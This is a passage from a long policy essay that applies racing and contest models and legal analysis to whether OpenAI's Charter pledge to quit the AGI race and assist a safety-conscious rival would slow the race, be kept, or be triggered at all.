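People in a laboratory behaved partly as the theory predicts. In the experiment reported in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik 1992), favourites who moved first spent more than they would have in the simultaneous equilibrium. Underdogs often, though not always, chose their best response, and the players wasted significantly more of the prize than players who had no chance to commit.

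### Whether a harder early race is a more dangerous one

Extra effort before the trigger would matter less if the pledge added more time after the trigger than the effort removed before it. At a stake of 7, total effort rises by 14%. If speed rises in full proportion, an assumption that favors the critics, a race to the trigger that would have taken five years takes about seven months less. If the rival gets there first and the pledger quits without helping, the last stage lasts two years longer. The rival comes first in 57% of cases, so the expected gain is 13 to 14 months, which is more than the time lost before the trigger.

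Help reverses this result. The early race then ends more than nine months sooner, while the last stage lasts nine months longer only if the rival wins the early race, an expected gain of about five months. On these numbers, AGI arrives roughly four months sooner under a pledge with help than under no pledge. A longer or shorter early race would change this difference.

Extra time may be more valuable near the end of the race than at the beginning. The baseline scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* runs 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist, and assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If that split is roughly right, a fast start followed by a slow finish is better than the reverse.

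The hurried start is also a concern in the same scenario, because safety knowledge accumulates over time. At the assumed rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Losing a month of this research before the trigger therefore raises the hazard at the dangerous stage as much as losing a month shortly after it.

Laboratories can also race by cutting precautions, and the pledge looks better on this measure than on effort. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be safer when the team behind it has less enmity, meaning that it minds losing less. A rival that would get 73 for coming first and 7 for coming second has an enmity of 0.90, barely above the 0.88 it would have without the pledge. A pledger with a stake of 40 has an enmity of only 0.30. If the capability gap is 0.2 and the rival is ahead,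 the pledge can raise the rival's safety from 0.23 to 0.67. If the pledger is ahead, the pledger's safety barely changes.

The pledge mainly gives the rival room to be careful, and a leader in this model always uses that room. With a stake of 7, the pledger minds losing as much as before, and the rival gains no room.

### The requirement to look safe

Defenders of the Charter's wording can reply that the promise excludes reckless projects, so a rival has to be careful to earn the prize. Some of the effort the pledge draws out should then go into safety.

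In the worked example, a rival that will not qualify faces the same race as it would without a pledge and can expect 19.5. A rival that is certain to qualify can expect 28.4 if the stake is 7 and 48.7 if the stake is 40. Qualifying is therefore worth about 9 at the lower stake and 29 at the higher one, compared with the 12.5 that each contestant would spend on the race with no pledge. The value grows with the stake because a pledger that cares about its rival's success also competes less hard against a rival it trusts.

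Suppose next that qualifying requires caution, so that each unit of the rival's effort produces less progress towards the trigger. With a stake of 7, the rival would still prefer to qualify if doing so reduced its speed by up to about 40%. With a stake of 40, the limit is about 80%. If caution slowed the rival by that much, it would progress more slowly than in the race with no pledge, and the critics' conclusion would be wrong even for a small stake.

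The figures hold only if the pledger can tell a careful rival from one that only looks careful. A rival will do whatever qualifies it while slowing it down least, which might be publishing a policy, hiring a well-known safety researcher or getting an outside audit. It also doesn't have to qualify until it reaches the trigger, so it could race first and reform later. And if the rival doubts that anyone would recognise the trigger, or that the pledger would judge it fairly, the reward for being careful shrinks in proportion.

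Spending more on safety is also different from slowing down. In the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories that each put 5% of their computing power into safety while racing face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule made all three raise that share to 25%, the chance would fall to 54%. If they instead agreed on the research pace that was best for them jointly, it would fall to 4%. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, but a rival could plausibly pass a test of safety-consciousness by raising its safety budget without slowing down.

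The paper applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in September 2026. The signatories agreed to safety controls and audits, but they can still work as fast as they like. According to the model, the race therefore continues at the same pace, since a laboratory's reward for speeding up stays the same. A pledger might use such audits as a ready-made test of which rivals are safety-conscious. If all the leading laboratories passed, the test would no longer distinguish between them, and the pledger would choose which one to help by speed alone.

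## The case that the promise would not be kept

A company makes its exit pledge years in advance, when keeping it requires no sacrifice, but would have to honour it when an enormous prize is within reach. Economists call this a commitment problem. Critics think it is severe for conditional exit pledges, because the company would be tempted to keep competing and few outsiders could stop it.

### What quitting costs at the trigger

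In the last-stage example, where the prize is 100, a pledger one step behind at the trigger gets an expected value of 7 from fighting on and nothing from quitting without compensation. A pledger that cared only about money would therefore break its promise, and a rival that understood this would never have believed it.

Doubt that the promise would be kept weakens the argument that the pledge makes rivals race harder, because the pledge can only do so if rivals find it believable. Suppose the assistant's stake is 7 and the rival thinks the pledger is equally likely to keep or break its promise. Total effort in the race to the trigger is then about 27, compared with 28.4 if the rival is certain of the exit and 25 if it expects no exit.

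The pledger could still keep its promise if the rival paid it to quit. In the same example, the pledger's exit is worth 16 to the rival, or 23 if the pledger also halves the rival's costs. Any payment between 7 and 16 would leave both better off than racing on, and a pledger that expected one would want to quit when the time came, which would make the promise self-enforcing. If being the rival's assistant were worth 5 to the pledger, a payment of 2 would be enough. Any cost to the pledger of helping would raise the minimum payment by the same amount.

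The range depends on when the pledger quits and how patient the contestants are. These figures use the same illustrative equations as before:

| Position when the pledger quits | Least it would accept | Most the rival would pay for exit | Most the rival would pay for exit and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step behind | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Level with the rival | 32 | 41 | 48 |
| One step behind, discount rate 20% instead of 5% | 4 | 7 | 17 |

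A pledger has a reason to wait if it can plausibly say it is unclear whether the trigger has been met. If it draws level while waiting, it will want at least 32 to leave, over four times as much as when it was behind. The total gain from a deal is about 9 in both cases, so a bargain is still possible, but the pledger's own stake is much less likely to be enough to make it leave.

The payment has a commitment problem too. A pledger that had been paid 10 in advance would still gain 7 by rejoining the race. If the rival instead promised to pay afterwards, it would save 10 by refusing once the pledger had quit. An enforceable contract could solve both problems, if the law allowed one.

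Firms often keep promises they would rather break because they want people to trust their later promises. That motive is weaker here, since the promise comes due near the end of the race, and a company that expects AGI to transform the economy may care little about its reputation afterwards.

The company's staff may be a better safeguard. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which describes an early OpenAI plan to make countries compete to fund the company. Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. If researchers felt as strongly about the exit promise, breaking it might lose the company more in staff than the 7 it stood to gain.

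### When the laggard would leave anyway

In some races the laggard gives up without promising to, so the pledge is redundant. This can happen in the model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) when two firms would both lose money by racing to the end but one alone would make a profit.

The leader has the better chance of winning at every later date, so it would always be willing to stay longer than the follower. The follower can work this out from the start, so it leaves at once.

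The result depends on three conditions. First, the race must be too expensive for two firms to finish. Second, each firm must be able to see what the other is doing, because a follower that can work unobserved for a while might overtake before the leader reacts. Third, the follower must be unable to get ahead without first catching up, because it has a reason to stay in the race if a single discovery can put it in front.

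The laggard in the worked example stays in the race because it spends only about 3 a year on research, and nothing if it stops. If every contestant also had to pay a fixed amount of about 4 a year to remain, the laggard's position would be worth nothing and it would leave without a pledge. Two level firms would still race, because each of their positions would be worth 28.

If money is all that matters, the pledge changes nothing. The laggard would leave anyway if the fixed cost were above that level, and would break its promise if the cost were below it. The pledge can matter only if something else, such as a payment, a legal duty or loyalty to the mission, outweighs what the laggard would gain by staying. That gain is smallest when the laggard is already close to leaving.

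A small laboratory that was running out of money might well drop out without a pledge, but a company that could still raise tens of billions of dollars probably wouldn't. Frontier laboratories have very high fixed costs, which seem to make a pledge redundant by giving a trailing laboratory reason to quit anyway, but they have already spent much of that money on chips and data centres and wouldn't recover it by quitting. They also sell products while they race and keep much of their research secret, and a new method could put a trailing laboratory ahead.

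### Who could hold the company to its promise

OpenAI wrote the Charter and can rewrite it, but other documents have lent it some legal force.

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm was a company managed by its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, quotes the operating agreement, under which the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit's board could therefore have ordered the company to quit the race against investors' wishes. The campaigners argue that the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, could have enforced that duty.

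In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By default, directors of such a company must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that included the Charter.

The Delaware and California conditions differ slightly. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company only to "publish" the Charter, which the memorandum describes as containing the principles the company will use.

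Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that OpenAI is required to adopt the Charter and has therefore committed itself again to stop competing and assist the leader. But it concedes that this pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, and it isn't.

The California memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But OpenAI could probably change the Charter without breaching the memorandum's notice rules, which require it to give the state 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a new mission, a change of control or a move out of California. The Charter is not on that list, nor is it among the decisions that need the nonprofit's approval, such as amending the company's mission or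 selling most of its assets.

California could argue that it had bargained for the Charter as it stood in 2025. If California chose not to, a rival waiting for OpenAI's help would probably have no case of its own, because the rival is not a party to the memorandum.

The nonprofit's board has stronger influence because it appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. If an exit counts as such an issue, the directors would have to ignore what staying in the race was worth to shareholders, which is the 7 in the example. The Charter lists the clause under "Long-term safety", which supports that reading. But Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues".

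The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a release, and that nobody there resisted. This shows that the committee can slow the company down. But the powers listed in the California memorandum concern how OpenAI develops and deploys its own models, and it is unclear whether they would cover closing a research programme or lending engineers to a competitor.

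The nonprofit's board may not want to use its powers for an exit either. As of September 2026, every member except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Quitting would make such a rise much less likely. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, which would add shareholders who bought in expecting the company to compete.

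A contract between OpenAI and a rival would most directly bind both sides, although they could also agree to cancel it. Contracts with others can make the promise harder to keep. According to the *New Yorker* investigation, Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of demands while the company was negotiating its 2019 investment from Microsoft, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed, but Amodei later found that the deal let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

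Altman first denied that the provision existed, according to the same account, and later didn't remember the exchange. Amodei is not a neutral witness, because he now runs Anthropic, a competitor that might qualify for OpenAI's help. A veto over mergers would let an investor block the most complete form of assistance, though it would not stop OpenAI from halting its own work.

### Why antitrust law treats the two halves differently

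Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", so a violation requires an agreement. Felstead explains that a laboratory that stops developing a model on its own initiative is unlikely to break this rule, even if the effect on customers is the same as a cartel's. The promise to stop competing could therefore be lawful if OpenAI carried it out alone.

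Assistance is harder because it needs the rival's agreement. Felstead argues that a court might see that agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output. Courts usually condemn such deals under the *per se* rule, without asking whether they did any good. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue.

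A laboratory would have some defence. Courts have declined to apply the *per se* rule to unfamiliar arrangements and to industries that need some cooperation to offer a product. Felstead also cites a judge who considered the rule of reason the normal test when competitors combine their efforts to produce more. Real assistance, with engineers from both companies working on one system, fits that description better than a bare promise to stop competing.

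The payment that would make the promise self-enforcing is probably its riskiest part legally, because the leader would be paying its closest competitor to stop competing. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company's payment to keep a would-be competitor off the market could violate antitrust law, even as part of a patent settlement. Under current law, OpenAI's safest way to carry out the promise is to quit without payment, which it has the least reason to do.

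OpenAI could help in narrower ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Such cooperation restricts nobody's output and would fit the description of the clause as helping others "to advance safety". OpenAI could also publish its research without an agreement, but that would help every rival, including those it considered reckless.

A law could remove much of the uncertainty. Felstead notes that laboratories that paused because the law required it would not violate antitrust rules, and he surveys reforms that would protect voluntary safety cooperation. For now, a laboratory reluctant to keep its pledge can also cite the legal risk as a respectable reason not to help.

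### The record from 2018 to 2026

According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI show that he argued for the clause. He and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

OpenAI restated the promise in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but left out the trigger and any explicit commitment to stop.

Later that year, OpenAI made another promise that required a sacrifice, and its record on this one is easier to check. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that it received 1% to 2%. The researchers also believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When the team's co-leader complained, the chief technology officer told him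 the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

Sharing a fifth of its computing power would have been a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than leaving the race, so this is fairly strong evidence for the critics. There is some evidence on the other side: in August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of its model Astra as the model approached a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy. But that pause held back the company's own product for a limited time, whereas an exit would be open-ended and would give a competitor the lead.

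The clause nearly disappeared during OpenAI's restructuring. The company's first proposal, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter, and campaigners could not tell whether the clause would survive until the attorneys general secured their conditions in October 2025. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions". OpenAI has changed other statements of purpose more easily. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured.

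Meanwhile, Altman's forecasts made the clause look overdue. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started", and the *New Yorker* described this as arguably the moment when, under the Charter, OpenAI might stop competing.

In March 2026, an essay argued that OpenAI should now quit the race. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, Altman's predicted time to AGI had fallen to about two years, and OpenAI's best models trailed Anthropic's and Google's in public rankings. On that view, OpenAI had met the condition it had suggested for quitting.

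The argument shows how far the company's public statements had drifted from its Charter, but it doesn't prove a breach. The suggested trigger concerns one project's chance of success, and a forecast that somebody will build AGI within two years doesn't identify the project. Public rankings are also weak evidence of who is closest to AGI. The project would also have to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, and OpenAI has never said which rivals it thinks qualify. Felstead remarks that it is too early to worry about OpenAI changing its criteria, since it has not set any definite ones.

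In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles that leaves out the promise. Index.vn calls it a "180-degree shift" on competition. Some commentators have treated the new document as the Charter's replacement. In *Their principles*, for example, caput counts twelve mentions of AGI in the 2018 Charter and two in the "new version".

But the full clause was still on OpenAI's Charter page in mid-August 2026. The company may have little choice, since the California memorandum obliges it to publish the Charter. Even so, the clause's omission from the new principles suggests that OpenAI's leaders no longer present the promise as part of their strategy.

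The courts have not settled whether the promise is legally binding. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the company's founding vision to make money. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Kolter's testimony in the case about the safety committee concerned the release of models rather than the exit clause.

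OpenAI must also report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, and its first report is due around the end of October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm in that report that it still stands by the clause, and to explain what it has done to prepare to carry it out.

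## The case that no one would agree on who is ahead

Even a company that intends to keep an exit pledge will not act until it accepts that its rival has reached the trigger. Some critics think it never would, because the Charter names no referee and every laboratory has reasons to rate its own chances highly. The company would then race to the end without openly breaking its promise.

### Three disputes

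OpenAI and a rival could disagree about how far each has come, what they are racing towards, and whether the rival deserves help. A dispute over any of these could stop the pledge from taking effect.

The Charter's suggested trigger is a forecast, and small differences between estimates can decide whether a rival meets it. A rival with a success rate of 0.45 a year has a 59% chance of reaching AGI within two years, while a rate of 0.3 gives a 45% chance. These rates imply average waits of 2.2 and 3.3 years, so two honest forecasters who differ by about a year could disagree about whether OpenAI had to quit.

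Such forecasts can be very poor until late in a project. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that scientists' estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long its own bombs would take, but it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". A pledger needs to forecast both its own progress and its rival's, because the Charter's pledge applies only if the rival comes close "before we do".

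People can also disagree about where the finish line is. Felstead says that terms such as AGI are often ill-defined, and quotes a Google definition under which AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work. A laboratory could be close to meeting one definition and years away from meeting the other.

OpenAI has already had to negotiate with Microsoft over who decides whether it has reached AGI, because Microsoft's rights to its technology depended partly on the answer. At first, OpenAI's own board was to decide. In October 2025, the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. So companies can agree on an outside check when a lot of money depends on the answer. But the panel checks OpenAI's claims about itself. The Charter provides no such check for a claim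 that a rival is two years away from AGI, which would be harder to verify because the system would not yet exist.

The hardest question to settle may be whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Felstead quotes public commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, all promising AI that people can trust or that benefits everyone. Because these commitments are so similar, they do not help OpenAI choose between its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are also unlikely to judge each other generously, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and Amodei has accused it of betraying most of the Charter.

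If OpenAI had a 60% chance of accepting the rival's case on each of the three questions, and the judgements were independent, it would accept all three only 22% of the time.

### The pledge when the trigger is rarely admitted

Suppose that when a rival reaches the trigger first, the pledger admits it only one time in five. The race to the trigger described earlier, again with illustrative numbers, shows how much of the pledge's effect remains.

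If the pledger comes second, it quits one time in five. The rival's lead is worth 73 if the pledger quits and 57 if it races on, which averages 60.2. Coming second is worth 7 to the rival, so its prize spread is 53.2, compared with 50 if there were no pledge and 66 if the exit were certain. The pledger gets 57 for coming first. If it comes second, it gets its assistant's stake of 40 when it quits and the laggard's 7 when it races on, which averages 13.6, so its spread is 43.4.

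| How often the pledger admits the trigger | Total effort, stake 7 | Total effort, stake 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or no pledge | 25 | 25 |
| One time in five | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| One time in two | 26.9 | 21.2 |
| Always | 28.4 | 13.5 |

If the exit happens one time in five, the pledge does little good or harm. Doubt also weakens the good effect (less effort) faster than the bad one (more effort). With a stake of 7, the pledge adds nearly a quarter as much effort as it would if the exit were certain. With a stake of 40, it removes about a tenth as much as a certain exit would.

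The expected extra time after the trigger is also smaller. With a stake of 7, the rival reaches the trigger first, and the pledger quits, in only about one race in ten. An exit without help lengthens the last stage by about two years, so the expected gain is about two and a half months. The extra effort before the trigger would shorten a five-year race by nearly two months, leaving a net gain of less than a month.

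The one-in-five figure is a guess, and a sincere pledger might do better. A pledger with a stake of 40 loses 33 by denying a genuine trigger, so it would deny one only if it doubted the rival's claim. Better evidence could change its mind, but would not persuade a pledger that was denying the trigger for money.

### Why each side would misreport its position

A rival gains by appearing close to the goal, and it gains most when the appearance is false. In the last-stage example, the pledger's exit is worth 16 to a rival that is one step ahead, 41 to one that is level, and about 44 to one that is a step behind. A pledger that knows this has good reason to distrust a rival that claims to be ahead.

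A pledger that cares only about money has the opposite incentive, since it loses by quitting. Without lying, it can ask for more tests or dispute the definition of AGI while it tries to catch up.

A pledger with a larger stake is more likely to honour a genuine trigger, but also more likely to fall for a false one. With a stake of 40, it would rather help the rival than keep racing even when the two are level, because a level position is worth only 32 to it. It therefore has little reason to check the rival's claim carefully.

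Firms in ordinary research races also reveal progress to influence their rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several reasons economists have given for doing so, including showing strength or commitment and driving out risk-averse competitors. An exit pledge makes driving out a competitor more attractive, because one has promised in advance to leave. In the paper's model, firms choose whether to disclose a success, and knowledge passes between them only if the success comes early in the race. If AI laboratories behave the same way, their rivals would learn least late in the race, when the pledge's trigger matters.

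Boasting can also hurt the rival, because a third laboratory that had promised nothing might speed up if it learned that the leader was only slightly ahead. The rival would therefore prefer to make its case to the pledger in private, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether a refusal was reasonable.

The Soviet Union tried a bluff of this kind in the 1950s, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He wanted the United States to believe that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and estimated that it could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building faster. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the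 United States had more than 1,000.

The United States had promised nothing and was facing an enemy, so its reaction is weak evidence of how a laboratory that pledged willingly would behave. It is better evidence about laboratories that have made no pledge, which might respond to an exaggerated claim by racing harder.

### When knowing who leads makes a race safer

Better information could help teams agree on who is ahead, but it can also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where the best performer always wins, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to that model and find that the effect of openness depends on how much luck matters.

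In their version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, which could be an advanced AI. Capability, safety and enmity work as they do in the earlier model, with capability drawn between zero and a maximum μ. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. State 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

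where m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the smallest lead wins for certain.

When neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same level of safety. Neither can tell whether it is ahead, so neither knows whether reducing safety would help. This case is never more dangerous than the one where each state knows only its own capability.

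When states know only their own capabilities, the stronger ones take more precautions because they expect to win anyway. The danger comes from weak states, which assume they are behind, take fewer precautions and sometimes win.

When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because states that are nearly level cut precautions drastically. States that are far apart compete less. In the fully decisive case, the laggard is even less careful than the leader, and its safety is a tenth of the leader's when enmity is 0.9.

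Whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on how much luck affects the race. If luck plays a large part, sacrificing safety adds little to a state's chance of winning. States that know they are level quickly restore their precautions in response. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because they usually expect a wide gap, and a wide gap decides the race even with some luck. In the paper's plotted example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below.

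*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which models AI firms that promise to donate extreme profits, finds that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low enough. Public information might therefore work well alongside a sincere pledge if the pledger has a stake of 40, which gives it an enmity of only 0.30. With a stake of 7, its enmity is 0.88, and public information could make a close race worse.

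These results create a problem for the trigger. When the rival is far ahead, public information calms the race and makes the trigger easy to recognise, but the pledger has little to lose by quitting. The pledge could do more good when the two are nearly level, but measurements precise enough to settle who is ahead would also make it clear to both sides that the race is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in public view in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases don't test the model, since hostility and cost also affected what each country did.

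The paper also considers races in which either side's tests can cause a disaster, not only the winner's. Each state then bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit, so both take less care. In the fully decisive case where nobody knows any capability, with the same values of μ and enmity, the paper's formulas give a 20% chance of disaster if only the winner's safety counts and 56% if both sides' safety counts equally. A pledger that disputes the trigger keeps running its own experiments, so a long argument about who leads could itself be dangerous.

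### Hidden progress and hidden stops

Laboratories usually know more about the models they are developing than about those their rivals are developing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine how this affects two firms that have agreed to advance no faster than safety research. Each firm sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too.

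Suppose that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and that they discount the future at 30% a year. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but the thresholds follow from the paper's formulas for a constant disaster hazard:

| Disaster hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
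|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | About 10 months |
| 9% a year | About 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

Openness about internal models therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, firms race even when they can see each other's internal models, and if it is high enough, fear restrains them even when they can't. The lag also weakens an exit pledge, because a pledger that judged the trigger by its rival's public models would recognise it late, perhaps after the dangerous period had begun.

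A firm may also be unable to see that its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If firms see stops immediately, neither takes the technology past a certain ceiling. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because going further alone is not worth the risk.

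In one equilibrium without delays, a designated firm stops first, on the date that suits it best, and the other responds. The second firm does at least as well as the first, so each would prefer the other to be designated. An exit pledge is also a way of choosing in advance who stops first, although the leader is then meant to finish the work instead of stopping as well. If both firms believe they are ahead, each will expect the other to stop.

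The ceiling can fail when news is delayed. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there may also be equilibria in which both stop. If news travels faster, the race past the ceiling becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. A firm that continues after its rival stops gains ground until it learns of the stop. This gain is small when news is fast, while every month in which both continue is harmful, so the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion as the delay gets shorter.

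In the paper's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's lowers them by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. The disaster hazard is 1 a year, so racing leads to disaster after a year on average. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. At a hazard of 0.6, the threshold is seven years. Real laboratories would surely learn of a rival's exit sooner, so at hazards this high, slow news alone probably wouldn't keep them racing forever.

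Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be either rational or a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If news takes two years on average to arrive and the hazard is 1 a year, every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival has less than a 9% chance of being rational. If the firms think this chance is 50%, two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of racing forever. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the 9% threshold rises to 38% and the 4% limit rises to 37%. The firms therefore need to trust each other more when the technology is less dangerous, because they have less to fear from continuing.

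Faster news doesn't always help firms cooperate when trust is low. It encourages a firm to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting to check that its rival has stopped. In the main example, with about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, two rational firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years. When news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather wait for proof. Cooperation becomes possible again when the delay is below about seven months.

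An exit pledge avoids some of this waiting because only the pledger has to stop. But stops are permanent in this model, and a real pledger could restart its training runs. The leader would have to keep checking for restarts, and might feel unable to slow down while doing so.

### Who led in 2026

Public rankings did not settle who was ahead in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the highest score, 167, on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place early in the month. By the end of September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026).

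Testing methods can matter as much as the choice of index. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the ARC Prize Foundation's tests of Astra on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's memory-management features. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, but OpenAI could cite the higher one to argue that it was ahead.

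These scores also cover only models that companies have made available for testing, so a company with a much stronger internal model could trail in every public ranking.

Anthropic has also made its restraint depend on who is ahead. In February 2026, a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, took effect. The new version dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

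OpenAI's promise applies when a qualifying rival is ahead of it, but Anthropic's pause applies only when Anthropic is well ahead. If both companies accepted that Anthropic had a large lead, OpenAI might have to quit and Anthropic would have room to pause. If the lead were narrow, OpenAI might still have to quit, but Anthropic would be free to keep racing. If the two were level, neither commitment would restrain them.

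Both companies therefore have an incentive to believe the race is close, since a tie spares OpenAI from quitting and Anthropic from pausing. The September 2026 rankings would have given both evidence for that belief.

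## Does one contestant's withdrawal slow the rivals that remain?

Supporters and critics of the pledge first disagree about what the other contestants do after the pledger quits. With only two contestants there is little to dispute, because the exit leaves the leader without a rival. But OpenAI has several rivals, and its promise binds none of them. If it quit to help one laboratory, the others could speed up, slow down or carry on as before, and economists have built models in which each of these happens.

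In a basic Tullock contest between equals, one contestant's withdrawal makes each remaining rival try harder, though total effort falls. Three contestants competing for a prize of 100 spend about 22 each, or about 67 in total. When one leaves, the other two spend 25 each, or 50 in total.

### Lump sums and running costs

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found the same pattern in a race over time. Each of several identical firms pays a lump sum at the start, which buys it a success rate for the rest of the race. As the number of firms grows, each invests less, but the discovery still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. If a firm exits and at least two remain, each remaining firm invests more, but the discovery arrives later.

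Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept most of Loury's model but changed how firms pay. Each firm pays a running cost until one of them makes the discovery, on top of any fixed cost at the start. Each firm's effort then rises with the number of rivals, so when one firm exits, the others slow down.

The cost assumption matters because it determines what a firm saves when the race ends early. If the cost is a lump sum, the firm saves nothing. Another rival makes the investment less likely to pay off, so the firm spends less. With running costs, another rival also shortens the period over which the firm pays, so the expected cost of speed falls along with the expected reward. As in Grossman and Shapiro's race, the rival also gives the firm more to gain by winning now.

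The last-stage example can show both cases. There, a firm competing for a prize of 100 paid a running cost of 50x² a year for a success rate of x a year. In the last two columns of the table, each firm instead pays 50x² once, at the start. All the firms are on the last step, and the numbers are again illustrative.

| Firms racing | Rate each, running cost | Average wait | Rate each, lump sum | Average wait |
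|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.80 | 5 months | 0.47 | 9 months |
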